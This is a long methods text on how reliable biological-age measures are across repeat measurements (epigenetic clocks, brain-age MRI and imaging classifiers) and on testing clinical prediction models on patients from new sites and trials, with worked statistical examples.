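The ICC also depends on how much the participants differ. In a group of students whose lasting differences have a standard deviation of 2 years instead of 4, the same clock with the same noise would have an ICC of 4/9, or 0.44, for new samples. The SEM and MDC would stay the same.

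Hospital laboratories use a similar threshold in percentages, the reference change value (RCV). *Medium-term biological variation of sodium, potassium and chloride in whole blood* describes it as a test of whether a change is larger than biological variation and analytical noise can explain. The simple version is

RCV = z × √2 × √(CVₐ² + CVᵢ²)

where CVₐ is the analyser's variation and CVᵢ the within-person variation, both as percentages of the average. Zhai and colleagues used a logarithmic version, which allows more room for rises than for falls:

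RCV = 100% × [exp(±z√2 × σ) − 1], with σ² = ln(CVₐ² + 1) + ln(CVᵢ² + 1)

This version uses the variations as fractions, such as 0.087 for 8.7%. With z = 1.64, which suits a test for change in one direction, the limits for lymphocytes were −19.8% and +24.6%.

These limits depend heavily on the interval between samples. For LDL cholesterol, they were −5.6% and +5.9% over two hours of fasting, and −17.0% and +20.4% with day-to-day variation from a European database. A 10% fall in a patient's LDL after a month on a new diet would count as a real change by the two-hour limits but not by the day-to-day ones.

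The RCV applies to one person's change, not to a group average. Zhai and colleagues tested 33 other students before and an hour after they drank half a litre of water, and considered a change clinically significant only if the group's average change exceeded the RCV. Only lymphocytes exceeded it, falling by an average of 20.5%. Alkaline phosphatase, a liver and bone enzyme, rose by an average of 13%, below its RCV of 17.4%. But in a quarter of the students it rose by at least 18 units per litre, about a third of the average starting value.

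### Running the same blood through the laboratory again

Higgins-Chen, Thrush and colleagues (2022), in *A computational solution for bolstering reliability of epigenetic clocks*, compared two laboratory runs of the same 36 blood samples, so aging could not explain any difference between the runs. The median difference ranged from 0.9 to 2.4 years across six clocks, and the largest single difference was 8.6 years, for the PhenoAge clock.

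The chip measures many individual sites imprecisely. Leaving out the worst ones helped only a little. After the team dropped 80% of the sites, PhenoAge readings could still differ by more than 4 years, and stricter filtering made the clock much worse at predicting death. Principal component analysis, which finds patterns shared by many sites, worked far better. Ageing shifts thousands of sites together, but the noise is mostly unrelated from site to site, so the noise largely cancels out in a pattern drawn from 78,464 sites. After the team retrained the six clocks on these patterns, more than 90% of repeat readings agreed to within about 1.5 years, and PhenoAge's largest difference fell to 1.6 years.

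### Taking new blood from the same person

Sehgal, Borrus and colleagues (2026) tested whether epigenetic clocks that give consistent results when one blood sample is measured repeatedly also do so across new samples from the same person, in *Biological Versus Technical Reliability of Epigenetic Clocks and Implications for Disease Prognosis*. They applied 18 clocks to existing datasets and removed the effect of actual age before calculating intraclass correlation coefficients (ICCs).

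| What differed between repeats | People | Samples or runs each | ICCs of the clocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory run, EPIC chip | 196 | 2 | High for most |
| Laboratory run, 450K chip | 128 | 2 | High for most |
| Position on the slide | 4 | 16 | Below 0.75 for nine clocks |
| Method of extracting DNA | 10 | 3 | Lower for three clocks |
| Time, with a meal | 34 | 4 in one day | Moderate or poor for many |
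| Time, with a stress test | 34 | 4 in one day | Poor for several |
| Time, with air pollution | 16 | 3 over two days | Sharply lower |
| Time, at high altitude | 21 | 4 over a week | Close to good for several |

When the team pooled the laboratory reruns, most clocks had ICCs above 0.9, and a few older ones, such as Hannum and PhenoAge, were at about 0.7 to 0.8. With new blood samples, most were between 0.4 and 0.7, and none reached 0.9. GrimAge version 2, which predicts mortality, and DunedinPACE, which measures the pace of ageing, were excellent in the laboratory reruns but among the least stable with new samples. PCGrimAge, a principal-component clock, and SystemsAge did comparatively well in both comparisons. Two of the researchers are named as inventors in a patent application for SystemsAge, so its good result especially needs an independent check.

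The two kinds of reliability were uncorrelated across the 18 clocks (r = 0.02). This supports measuring them separately, although the correlation is a weak test because many of the laboratory ICCs were close to the top of the scale.

The drop in ICC from above 0.9 to between 0.4 and 0.7 may also exaggerate the biological noise. The two large sets of laboratory reruns came from people aged 36 to 91, while most of the new-blood data came from people in their late teens and twenties. Young people probably differ less from one another in biological ageing, which lowers the ICC even if the noise is the same, as in the student example above. An SEM in years would avoid this problem.

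Low ICCs are common among other blood markers. Sehgal and colleagues cite 0.75 for insulin when people eat or fast, and 0.0 for interleukin-6, a marker of inflammation, around exercise.

Laboratory noise alone can change a study's conclusion. Sehgal and colleagues used data from participants in an Alzheimer's study whose blood had been run twice in the laboratory. They picked one run at random for each person, tested whether each clock was associated with later scores on a test of memory and thinking, and repeated this 1,000 times. With noisy clocks, the evidence for an association ranged from none to highly significant. Only the choice of laboratory run changed between repeats, yet the paper links this spread to the clocks' biological ICCs. DunedinPACE also counts against that link, because it gave steady results despite its low ICC on new blood.

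### Whether the meal was to blame

The meal and stress data came from *Biological stability of DNA methylation measurements over varying intervals of time* (Apsley, Ye and colleagues, 2023). Young adults attended two sessions a week apart, one with a stressful task at noon and one without. In both sessions, the researchers drew blood four times between 11:30 and 16:15 and served a meal between the third and fourth draws, so the "stress" condition also included a meal.

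Apsley and colleagues calculated ICCs for single methylation sites, not for clocks. In the session without stress, these were the medians:

| Interval | Meal in between | Median ICC |
|---|---|---|
| 75 minutes | No | 0.47 |
| 135 minutes | No | 0.45 |
| 150 minutes | Yes | 0.50 |
| 285 minutes | Yes | 0.31 |
| One week | Baseline samples | 0.28 |

Eating made no visible difference, but a longer gap between samples did. In the stress session, the medians were higher, between 0.62 and 0.65, and did not fall over 285 minutes. These figures are rough because the comparisons without stress had only 13 or 14 people, although Sehgal and colleagues list 34 for the meal condition. Each person's samples were also all on the same slide, so any difference between slides would look like a lasting difference between people and raise the ICC.

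Sehgal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not sample similar people at the same times without the event. Their results therefore show that clock readings can change within hours, but not that a meal or stress causes the change.

Time of day is another possible cause. Koncevičius, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Epigenetic age oscillates during the day*, used blood taken from a healthy 52-year-old man every three hours for three days. They removed most of the neutrophils, the most common white blood cells, and found a 24-hour cycle in 13 of 17 clocks. The original Horvath clock estimated his age as 55.3 at about 11:30 p.m. and 58.5 at about 11:30 a.m. Its principal-component version also rose, from 52.4 to 54.8, because it removes laboratory noise but not a real daily rhythm.

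One man's data can't show how large the cycle is in other people, so Koncevičius and colleagues also looked at Apsley's data. Between 12:45 and 16:15, 15 of the 17 clocks fell, nine of them significantly. Sehgal and colleagues found no systematic shift in the same data and treated the changes as random. The two teams must have tested for a shift in different ways. Their disagreement matters because random variation calls for more samples, while a daily cycle means blood should be taken at the same hour.

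### Why correcting for immune cells lowered the ICCs

Each type of white blood cell has its own methylation pattern, and the mix of cells changes during the day. Sehgal and colleagues expected that correcting for the mix would make clocks more stable. They estimated the proportions of seven cell types from the methylation data and removed their effect by regression. Biological ICCs fell for nearly all clocks. PhenoAge's rose markedly and two others' slightly, but all three increases were within the margin of error. The team concluded that immune cells carry a real ageing signal and that routine correction may remove it.

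That may be right, but the ICC can fall even when repeat measurements agree more closely. In the example clock, suppose the correction cuts the between-person variance from 16 to 6 and the day-to-day variance from 4 to 2. The ICC falls from 0.76 to 6/9, or 0.67, but the SEM also falls, from 2.2 to 1.7 years. People differ in their immune cells for lasting reasons, such as past infections, so a correction can easily remove more variance between people than within them. The corrected clock might then be better for following one patient but worse for comparing patients. Reporting the SEM before and after correction would show whether the repeats agreed more or less closely here.

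The correction may also be incomplete. In Koncevičius and colleagues' analysis, it removed the significant cycles in the 52-year-old man, but readings from four clocks still differed between 12:45 and 16:15 in Apsley's participants. Six clocks also cycled in purified neutrophils from three men, where the mix of cell types can't explain the change.

### Brain scans half an hour apart

Brain-age models estimate a person's age from an MRI scan. In *Longitudinal brain-age predictions comprising long-duration spaceflight missions* (2026), Tang, Patil and colleagues tested three of these models on cosmonauts, astronauts and people who stayed on Earth. The researchers had 163 pairs of scans taken half an hour apart.

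| Model | ICC | SEM | MDC | Average error against actual age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCCQRNN | 0.94 | 1.35 years | 3.73 years | 4.0 years |
| S4_R4 + GPR | 0.94 | 1.38 years | 3.81 years | 6.0 years |
| CNN3 | 0.97 | 0.81 years | 2.24 years | 11.1 years |

For the first model, the minimal detectable change is 1.96 × 1.414 × 1.35, or about 3.7 years. Noise alone should produce a larger difference in about 5% of pairs, or eight of the 163, but 12 pairs exceeded the limit. Surprisingly, no pair exceeded the limit with the other two models.

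CNN3 was the most repeatable model but by far the least accurate. It estimated the participants' ages about 11 years too high on both scans. Its developers had trained it mostly on people over 60, while the participants averaged 44.

Tang and colleagues chose a half-hour interval to rule out biological change, which suits measuring scanner noise. But it doesn't follow that a change above the MDC reflects "genuine biological processes", as they conclude. The cosmonauts' scans before and after flight were about nine months apart, long enough for a scanner to be serviced or a person's fluid balance to change. Spaceflight also increases the fluid around the brain, which is a biological change but not necessarily ageing. For triglycerides, a blood fat, within-person variation was 5.5% over two hours in Zhai and colleagues' study, compared with 19.8% from day to day in the European database. Brain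 age may vary less from day to day than triglycerides do, but scans half an hour apart can't show whether it does.

A group average can reveal changes smaller than the MDC for one person. With one scan before and one after flight, scanner noise would move the average for 22 cosmonauts by up to 3.73/√22, or 0.8 years. By the first model's estimate, their brain age was 0.84 years further ahead of their actual age after flight than before. This is barely more than scanner noise could produce, and the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

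### Several images from one visit

An image classifier can score the same patient very differently on images taken minutes apart. In *Improving the repeatability of deep learning models with Monte Carlo dropout*, Lemay, Hoebel and colleagues (2022) tested repeatability on four tasks. For three of them, they had several images of each patient from the same visit. One model scored two photographs of the same precancerous cervix at 0.01 and 0.98, where 0 means normal and 1 means pre-cancer. For the fourth task, knee arthritis, they had only one image per knee and mirrored it to make the second, which is probably an easier test.

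The table shows how often two-category models put images of the same patient in different categories. The models in the last column use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. Researchers normally use it only during training. Lemay and colleagues also left it on after training, ran each image through the model many times and averaged the predictions.

| Task | Ordinary model | Average with dropout |
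|---|---|---|
| Cervical pre-cancer | 23% | 13% |
| Breast density | 22% | 19% |
| Eye disease in premature babies | 31% | 25% |
| Knee arthritis, mirrored images | 5% | 2% |

About 20 runs gave nearly all the benefit, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. The method worked better for classifiers than for models that predict severity on a continuous scale. For the eye disease, it raised a continuous-scale model's disagreement rate from 16% to 47%.

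Some imaging models are much steadier. Pai, Bontempi and colleagues (2024), in *Foundation model for cancer imaging biomarkers*, tested two models on repeat CT scans of 26 lung cancer patients and found ICCs of 0.984 and 0.966. The ICCs are probably this high because tumours differ much more between patients than between scans of the same patient. The steadier model had an AUC of only 0.64 for predicting two-year survival in a larger group, so its high ICC is little evidence that it is useful.

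### Patients near a threshold

In Lemay and colleagues' study, predictions varied most near the boundaries between categories. Training favors confident predictions, so a small change in lighting or angle can shift the prediction for a borderline image from one extreme to the other.

Even without that effect, borderline patients change category often. Suppose a clinic offers further tests to anyone whose brain age is at least 5 years above their actual age, and one woman's average over many scans would be 4 years above. With an SEM of 1.35 years, a scan would put her over the threshold if it overestimated her brain age by more than 1 year (0.74 SEMs), which happens 23% of the time. Two scans would put her in different categories 35% of the time (2 × 0.23 × 0.77). For a man whose average is 1 year above, fewer than 1 scan in 500 would cross the threshold. A model's overall disagreement rate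 therefore depends on how many patients are near the cut-off, and a rate from a specialist clinic may not apply to a screening programme.

### Making repeat measurements agree

The easiest way to reduce this noise is to standardise conditions, for example by taking blood at the same hour and after the same period of fasting, and by using the same chip or scanner. Apsley and colleagues recommend a standard sampling time in trials that use epigenetic clocks. This helps only while the clinic follows the rules, so a repeat-measurement study under strict conditions will underestimate the noise in a clinic that takes blood whenever patients arrive.

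Averaging also helps, provided that the repeats include the main source of variation. If a patient gives samples on n days and the laboratory measures each one m times, the variance of the average is

CVᵢ²/n + CVₐ²/(n × m)

A person's triglycerides vary by 19.8% from day to day (CVᵢ), and the measurement itself varies by 2.3% (CVₐ), so a single measurement has a total variation of 19.9%. Averaging ten measurements of the same tube lowers this only to 19.8%, while averaging one measurement from each of four days lowers it to 10.0%.

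The ICC of an average of k measurements is

k × ICC/[1 + (k − 1) × ICC]

so three measurements raise an ICC of 0.5 to 0.75. Apsley and colleagues suggest three measurements over three days.

Evans, Howson and colleagues (2025) applied a model that estimates biological age from an electrocardiogram (ECG) to 337,415 recordings from 46,960 heart patients. Estimated age rose by an average of 0.7 years per calendar year, but with a standard deviation of 4.1. Using all of a patient's recordings instead of one improved the c-statistic for predicting death from 0.747 to 0.763, and the gain levelled off at about ten recordings. Some of the gain may come from having more recent recordings rather than from averaging out noise.

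Model builders can also choose more reliable inputs. The principal-component clocks do this indirectly, and DunedinPACE uses only sites whose measurements repeat well in the laboratory. In Apsley and colleagues' data, DunedinPACE's sites also varied less than the average site between blood draws. Yet the clock had a poor ICC in the stress session, so researchers have to test the finished model as well as its inputs.

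Finally, a report can give a range. For a brain age of 52 and an SEM of 1.35 years, the 95% range is 52 ± 1.96 × 1.35, or about 49 to 55. This range covers only the noise in the repeat study, not any constant error. CNN3's range, for example, would be narrower but centred 11 years too high. Doctors can also compare a new result with the patient's earlier ones. *From population science to the clinic* (2025) argues against using epigenetic clocks for decisions about individuals, even if researchers solve the technical problems. That caution seems justified for clocks with biological ICCs of 0.4 to 0.7.

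### Smoothing away real change

A model that returned each patient's actual age would have an almost perfect ICC but give a doctor no new information. Some clocks, including GrimAge, partly do this because actual age is one of their inputs. In *From ageing clocks to human digital twins in personalising healthcare*, Pusparum, Thas and colleagues (2025) followed 30 healthy people aged 45 to 59 for 13 months and found ICCs of 0.70 to 0.94. These are higher than Sehgal and colleagues' ICCs for repeats within a day, probably in part because they reflect lasting differences in actual age.

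Two of the less stable clocks, one based on routine clinical tests and one on blood proteins, seemed to follow people's weekly reports of physical complaints more closely. If so, some of their instability was useful information about health, and averaging over several weeks would hide it. But with 30 people and many clocks to compare, this pattern could easily be due to chance.

One way to check for too much smoothing is to test a clock on events that should change it. Borrus, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) did this in *When to Trust Epigenetic Clocks*, using blood taken before and after major surgery, cancer treatment and COVID-19. They tested six clocks designed for reliability and six older ones, and at least four of the 12 rose after each event. Across the three events, the reliable clocks rose significantly in 12 of 18 tests and the older ones in 7 of 18. Reducing the noise evidently did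 not remove the response to serious illness or treatment, though it might still hide smaller changes.

Borrus and colleagues also looked at three trials of diets, supplements or exercise in which one clock had fallen significantly. None of the other 11 clocks confirmed the result in any trial. The researchers suggest trusting a change more when several reliable clocks agree. That is sensible, but all the clocks use the same blood sample, and Koncevičius and colleagues found that many of them rise and fall together during the day. If a trial took the first sample at noon and the second in the evening, several clocks could agree that the participants had become younger. A comparison group sampled at the same hours would reveal the mistake.

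## Testing the model on different groups of patients

A model that gives consistent predictions for the same person can still do badly on people unlike those in its training set. Cross-validation can't reveal this, because the patients held out in each round come from the same study as the rest. They met the same entry criteria, and usually the same clinics treated them and the same staff judged their outcomes. To find out whether a model works elsewhere, researchers have to test it on patients from another time, place or study.

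### Choosing the new patients

| Test patients | What the test can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Later patients at the same site | Whether performance holds as patients and care change | Performance at other sites |
| Patients at another site | Performance with different patients, staff and equipment | Whether a third site would resemble either of the first two |
| Patients in another trial | Performance under a different protocol, and often with a different drug | Performance in ordinary care, because trials select their patients |
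| Each group in turn, after training on the others | How much performance varies between groups | Performance in a kind of place that none of the groups represents |

Costa, de Sousa and colleagues (2026), in *Methodological guidance on clinical prediction models in mental health research*, compared several of these tests on one dataset. They predicted depression scores, on a scale from 0 to 30, for 5,372 pregnant women in 13 countries. The typical error was 5.31 to 5.40 points, depending on the modelling method, when they split the women at random. It was 5.42 to 5.45 when they trained on women surveyed before November 2020 and tested on women surveyed later, and 5.49 to 5.60 when they trained on Western and Central Europe and tested on South America, Israel and Turkey.

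The choice of test patients therefore mattered more than the choice of method, though the largest difference was only about 5%. Each test used different women, so if depression scores varied more in one group, the error there would be larger even if the model worked equally well.

Costa and colleagues consider validation on separate data from other places to be the gold standard, and testing on later patients to be second best. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, advise against holding back later years or one region while building a model. If a team trains on the older data, the model may reflect outdated care. If it trains on the newer data, the test only measures how well the model would have worked in the past. Either way, the model learns from fewer patients.

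They recommend internal-external cross-validation, which works like the grouped cross-validation that keeps each patient's records together, except that each group is a whole hospital, region or trial. The groups should match the model's intended use. For example, each group should be a hospital if the model will be used in new hospitals. Researchers calculate discrimination and calibration in each left-out group, with confidence intervals, and report the average and how much the results vary between groups. They then build the final model on data from all the groups.

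The ISARIC 4C model predicts whether patients with COVID-19 will deteriorate. Its developers had data on 74,944 people from nine regions of the UK. When they left out each region in turn and tested the model on it, the c-statistic was always between 0.75 and 0.77. This is good evidence that the model would perform similarly in another UK region in the same period, but weaker evidence that it would do so in another country or with a later variant of the virus.

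Leaving out groups makes better use of the data than a single split, so Collins and colleagues' advice suits any team with data from several sites. A team with data from only one hospital can't follow it, and testing on later patients may be the best check it can do alone.

### Five trials of schizophrenia drugs

Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024) had unusually suitable data for such tests in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, the study whose random forests Vos and colleagues reran. The data came from five randomised trials, all funded by the company Janssen, that compared antipsychotic drugs with placebo. The trials enrolled 1,962 people aged 12 to 81 at 194 sites on four continents. All five measured symptoms with the same 30-item scale, and 1,513 patients had scores both at the start and after four weeks. The main outcome was remission at four weeks by a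 standard definition, which requires the core symptoms to be mild or absent.

| Trial | Patients | In remission | Average starting score (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, first episode | 321 | 47.4% | 103.0 (14.3) |
| Adults, chronic illness, trial 1 | 430 | 30.0% | 92.4 (13.0) |
| Adults, chronic illness, trial 2 | 481 | 31.8% | 92.9 (10.9) |
| Older adults | 99 | 24.2% | 91.1 (8.8) |
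| Teenagers | 182 | 31.9% | 90.0 (13.1) |

The models had 217 predictors, including age, psychiatric history, symptom ratings, blood and urine tests, the treatment each patient received, and combinations of the treatment with the other variables. The model was an elastic net, a relative of the lasso with two penalty settings. For each trial, the team tried 400 combinations of the two and kept the one that did best in tenfold cross-validation, repeated ten times. They then tested the models in four ways:

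| Test | Average balanced accuracy | Range | Better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the patients used for training | 0.72 | 0.66–0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| Cross-validation within one trial | 0.60 | 0.56–0.67 | 3 of 5 |
| Trained on one trial, tested on another | 0.54 | 0.48–0.61 | 3 of 20 |
| Trained on four trials, tested on the fifth | 0.54 | 0.50–0.58 | 2 of 5 |

The pattern was the same with three other definitions of improvement and with random forests, although the random forests fitted their own training patients even more closely.

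Chekroud and colleagues describe the results outside the original trial as no better than chance. PsychiatryOnline's *Many AI-Guided Psychosis Prediction Tools Not Much Better Than Chance* (2024) goes further and wrongly reports that the models "failed to break 50%" in other trials, where their average was 54%.

The average balanced accuracy of 0.54 over the five left-out trials probably reflects a little real skill, since its standard error is only about 0.017, but far too little to help a doctor choose a treatment. A model with a true balanced accuracy of 0.54 would often fail to count as better than chance in any single trial. Only 24 of the older adults went into remission, so a model that guessed could score anywhere between about 0.38 and 0.62 on them by luck. In the largest trial, the range for guessing would be about 0.45 to 0.55.

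### Why the models failed

Balanced accuracy fell by 0.18, from 0.72 to 0.54. Two thirds of that drop, from 0.72 to 0.60, occurred within the trials, so differences between the trials can't explain it. The models had learned chance patterns in their training patients. The remaining drop of 0.06 may be slightly exaggerated, because the team chose the best of 400 penalty settings using the same cross-validation rounds that produced the 0.60, and this usually makes the chosen setting look a little better than it is.

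Chekroud and colleagues offer three explanations for the poor results in other trials. One is that the patients were too different, since "schizophrenia" covers people at very different stages of illness. Predictions beat chance in only three pairs of trials, all drawn from the three adult trials, which fits this explanation. But the pattern did not hold consistently under other definitions of improvement, and the team found little evidence that predictions carried over even between the most similar trials.

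Alternatively, the data may have been the wrong kind or too few. The trials had no information on patients' social circumstances, which had helped to predict outcomes in an earlier study of first-episode psychosis. The trials of older adults and teenagers also had more predictors than patients. However, pooling four trials gave the models between 1,032 and 1,414 patients to learn from and did not improve average performance. If more patients would help, many more are probably needed.

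Their third explanation is that trials differ in context, meaning how they recruit patients, which drug they test and how they treat people. These are the same for everyone within a trial, so a model trained on one trial can't learn their effects. This is plausible but hard to test with five trials that differ in several ways at once. Large companies ran all five to similar protocols, so context probably varied less than it would between ordinary clinics.

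These data may also have contained little predictive information. Even within their own trials, the models averaged only 0.60, and two of the five were not clearly better than guessing. An earlier conference abstract, *T107. WHY VALIDATION MATTERS* (Chekroud, 2018), supports this with a similar analysis of five antipsychotic trials, using 125 predictors and a 25% fall in symptoms as the outcome. Balanced accuracy was between 48% and 60.6% when a model trained on half of a trial's patients and predicted the other half, and between 48.9% and 58.7% when it trained on four trials and predicted the fifth.

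Outcomes were about as hard to predict for new patients from the same trial as for patients from a different one. The comparison is rough, because halving a trial leaves a small training set, and cross-validation within a trial gave up to 73.7%. But it suggests that much of the difficulty exists even within a single trial. Weak signal and small samples together explain the results at least as well as differences between the trials do.

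These results don't show that human biology caused the failure, because the patients, drugs, clinics and interviewers all changed together from one trial to the next. The models' only biological data were routine laboratory tests and measures such as vital signs. The outcome came from ratings at a single time point, so another interviewer, or the same one a week later, might have classified some patients differently. To isolate the effect of changing trials, the team could have tested each model on equally large groups of new patients from its own trial and from another. Even then, a difference could come from the patients' biology, their circumstances or the way staff rated them.

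In the PsychiatryOnline article, Chekroud compares prediction studies in small samples to phase 1 drug trials, where doctors expect many promising drugs to fail later. Joshua Gordon, then the outgoing director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, suggests adding inexpensive computer-based tests of how patients think and behave. Chekroud doubts that genetic tests and brain scans could be used on the scale prediction would need.

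### How the mix of patients changes the scores

A model's AUC can fall at a new hospital even if every probability it predicts is correct. Suppose a model sorts patients into three groups with a 10%, 30% or 50% chance of remission, and these probabilities are correct at two hospitals with 1,000 patients each. Hospital A has many patients in the 10% and 50% groups, while most of hospital B's patients are in the 30% group.

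| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a 10% chance | 400 | 100 |
| Patients with a 30% chance | 200 | 800 |
| Patients with a 50% chance | 400 | 100 |
| Total who go into remission | 300 | 300 |
| AUC | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Balanced accuracy, predicting remission at 50% | 0.69 | 0.55 |

The AUC for hospital A is calculated by comparing each of the 300 patients who go into remission with each of the 700 who don't. Counting ties as half, the model ranks 153,000 of the 210,000 pairs correctly, or 73%. At hospital B, it ranks 123,000 of 210,000 correctly, or 59%. In most pairs there, both patients have the same predicted chance, so the model can't rank one above the other. The drop in balanced accuracy is as large as many that researchers describe as a failure to generalise, though the model predicts each patient's chance as accurately at B as at A.

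Calibration can differ between hospitals because of a factor the model doesn't include. Suppose that, among patients with a predicted 30% chance of remission, those who became ill recently have a 40% chance and those with a long illness have a 20% chance. If hospital A has equal numbers of each, 30% is right on average. If nine in ten of these patients at hospital B have a long illness, only 22% will go into remission (0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 20%). The model is too optimistic at hospital B, although the illness and the treatment work the same way at both hospitals.

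Researchers can check how much of a fall in AUC comes from the spread of risks by calculating the AUC that the new patients would produce if all the predicted risks were correct. For hospital B, this is 0.59. If the observed AUC is also 0.59, the spread of risks explains the fall. If the observed AUC is 0.52, the model's predicted risks for hospital B are also wrong.

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, cite a study that made a similar adjustment for 104 cardiovascular disease models. The median c-statistic was 0.76 in the development data and 0.64 in new data. Adjusting for differences between the patients raised the second figure to 0.68. So about a third of the fall came from the new patients being more alike, which makes sense because they came from clinical trials.

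### Models that held up elsewhere

Coutts, Mena and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, had better results with antipsychotics. They used data from 594 people with established schizophrenia in an American trial and 323 people with a first episode of psychosis in a European one. They trained on each trial and tested on the other, using 91 variables to predict outcomes after three months.

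| Outcome | Trained on established illness: own trial → other trial | Trained on first episode: own trial → other trial |
|---|---|---|
| Remission (balanced accuracy) | 69.0% → 63.5% | 62.4% → 65.7% |
| Symptom score at three months (correlation) | 0.68 → 0.40 | 0.44 → 0.58 |
| Percentage change in symptoms (correlation) | 0.15 → 0.20 | 0.23 → 0.14 |

A fourth outcome, a 25% fall in symptoms, was weakly predictable within each trial and did not carry over to the other.

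Chekroud and colleagues predicted remission by the same criteria, so the definition alone can't explain why Coutts and colleagues did better. One likely reason is that their patients varied more. Starting symptom scores had standard deviations of 17.8 and 20.0 in their trials, compared with 8.8 to 14.3 in the five earlier trials. Patients who start with milder symptoms need to improve less to reach remission, so a wider range of starting scores makes remission easier to predict, as at hospital A. Coutts and colleagues also followed patients for longer and included two tests of memory and thinking, which were among the more useful predictors.

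Coutts and colleagues tested how much their models' accuracy depended on starting severity by dividing patients into quarters by severity. The established-illness model had an overall balanced accuracy of 69.0%, but only 60% to 62.3% in the middle two quarters and 50% to 57.1% in the outer two. They argue from the middle quarters that the model used more than starting severity. That seems right, but starting severity probably contributed a good deal, because accuracy was lower in every quarter than overall. The first-episode model was less affected, with two quarters above its overall figure and two below.

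The model's ability to sort patients held up better than its calibration. Remission was much more common in the first-episode trial (67.8%) than in the trial of established illness (30.5%), and the model trained on established illness overestimated first-episode patients' risk of not recovering. The average gap between predicted and observed rates rose from 16 to 23 percentage points.

*Replication of machine learning methods to predict treatment outcome with antidepressant medications* reports a similar difference between outcomes when models were tested on a trial from another country. Compared with cross-validation, performance was about the same for remission but worse for response, which usually means a given percentage fall in symptoms. In both studies, performance held steady for the outcome defined by reaching a fixed level. A model can predict this outcome partly by learning that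 people who start less ill tend to end less ill, which is true almost everywhere but doesn't help a doctor choose which drug to prescribe.

*Generalizability of clinical prediction models in mental health* (Richter, Emden and colleagues, 2025) describes an even easier task. The team trained a model on 366 hospital patients with depression, using only five variables: general functioning, extraversion, neuroticism, childhood emotional abuse and physical complaints. In nine other samples, its predictions correlated with the severity of depression at between 0.48 and 0.73. But the model mainly estimated how depressed people were at the time, which measures such as functioning already partly reflect. Richter and colleagues present the work as a first step before the harder problem of predicting how patients respond to treatment.

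Models tested on patients from new sites have had mixed results. *Structural imaging predictors of ketamine response in treatment-resistant depression* describes a brain-scan model with a balanced accuracy of 60.0% in patients from other sites. It correctly identified 66.7% of those who responded but only 53.3% of those who did not. *Multimodal workflows optimally predict response to repetitive transcranial magnetic stimulation* describes models that predict response to a magnetic treatment for schizophrenia, tested by leaving out one site at a time. Balanced accuracy was 47.9% with clinical data alone, 71.1% with brain scans alone and 77.7% with clinical, genetic and scan data together. This supports the idea that earlier models lacked the right kind of data. However, combining scans with clinical data but not genetic data gave only 63.7%, so the result depends heavily on which data are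 combined and needs testing in another trial.

Predictions of how psychotic illness develops have also lost accuracy in new groups, by varying amounts. *Individualized prediction of three- and six-year outcomes of psychosis* reports that leaving out each of four sites in turn lowered accuracy by only 2.3 percentage points on average, though accuracy at single sites ranged from 53.0% to 69.7%. *Predicting conversion to psychosis using machine learning* follows up a model that had predicted with up to 90% accuracy which high-risk people would develop psychosis. In an earlier cohort from the same research programme, the models it tested performed better than chance but not well enough for clinical use.

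### Models that recognise the hospital

Testing on new sites is especially important for scans, because a network can learn to recognise the scanner or the hospital. Van Calster and colleagues describe a network that detected hip fractures on X-rays with a c-statistic of 0.78 after a random split. The c-statistic fell to 0.67 when researchers compared fracture and non-fracture patients of similar age, sex, weight and symptoms. It fell to 0.52 when they also matched the scanner model and how urgently a doctor had ordered the X-ray. The network had apparently relied on signs of which patients got which X-ray. A random split could not reveal this because the same signs were present in the training and test sets.

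Some recent networks for brain scans are about as accurate on sites left out of training as in ordinary cross-validation. *Intelligent diagnosis of major depressive disorder with edge convolution and contrastive learning* reports an accuracy of 66.2% on left-out sites and 67.8% in ordinary cross-validation. For attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), *Four-Source Voxel-Level 3D-CNN With Hierarchical Feature Fusion of rs-fMRI and sMRI Derivatives* reports an average accuracy of 74.9% across seven left-out sites and 74.8% in ordinary cross-validation.

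Two of those seven sites had only children without ADHD, so accuracy there measures specificity alone. Average accuracy on the other five was 76.5%. The paper argues that a network relying mainly on features that identify the site should have done worse on sites it had never seen. This is a sound argument that the network did not rely mainly on such features. But all seven sites belonged to one research dataset, and ordinary clinics may differ from them more than the seven differ from one another.

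### Predicting performance at the next hospital

An average over several sites is not enough for a hospital that wants to know how a model will do there. A prediction interval gives the range in which performance at a new, similar site is likely to fall:

m ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

Here m is the average over k sites, τ² is the variance of true performance between sites, SE is the standard error of m, and t comes from the t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. Suppose a model has AUCs of 0.82, 0.78, 0.75, 0.71 and 0.64 at five hospitals, each with a standard error of 0.02.

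1. The average is 0.74, and the variance of the five AUCs is 0.00475.
2. Part of that variance is sampling error, 0.02² = 0.0004. Subtracting it leaves τ² = 0.00435.
3. The squared standard error of the average is 0.00475/5 = 0.00095.
4. With five sites, t is 2.78, so the interval is 0.74 ± 2.78 × √0.0053, or 0.54 to 0.94.

The 95% confidence interval is much narrower, at 0.65 to 0.83, but it covers only the average AUC across hospitals. The model could still be excellent or almost useless at the sixth hospital. Software for combining studies gives larger sites more weight and usually transforms the AUC to keep the upper limit from exceeding 1. Some programs use k − 2 degrees of freedom, which widens the prediction interval further.

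Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts death in hospital from COVID-19, which researchers tested in 24 cohorts from 16 countries. The average c-statistic was 0.77, with a prediction interval of 0.63 to 0.87. The ratio of observed to expected deaths averaged 0.65, with an interval of 0.23 to 1.89. A new hospital could therefore see anywhere from less than a quarter to almost twice the number of deaths the model predicts.

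Accuracy can also appear to vary between sites because of chance alone. *ASD-SWNet* lists the accuracy of a network that diagnoses autism from brain scans at each of 17 left-out sites. Accuracy ranges from 63.6% to 79.4%, but the sites had between 11 and 172 people, and at a site with 44 people, the standard error is about 7 percentage points. Cochran's Q, a standard test for differences between sites, gives 11.3 for these figures, while chance alone would give about 16 on average. The estimated variance between sites (τ²) is therefore zero, although with such small sites, the test could easily miss real differences of a few percentage points.

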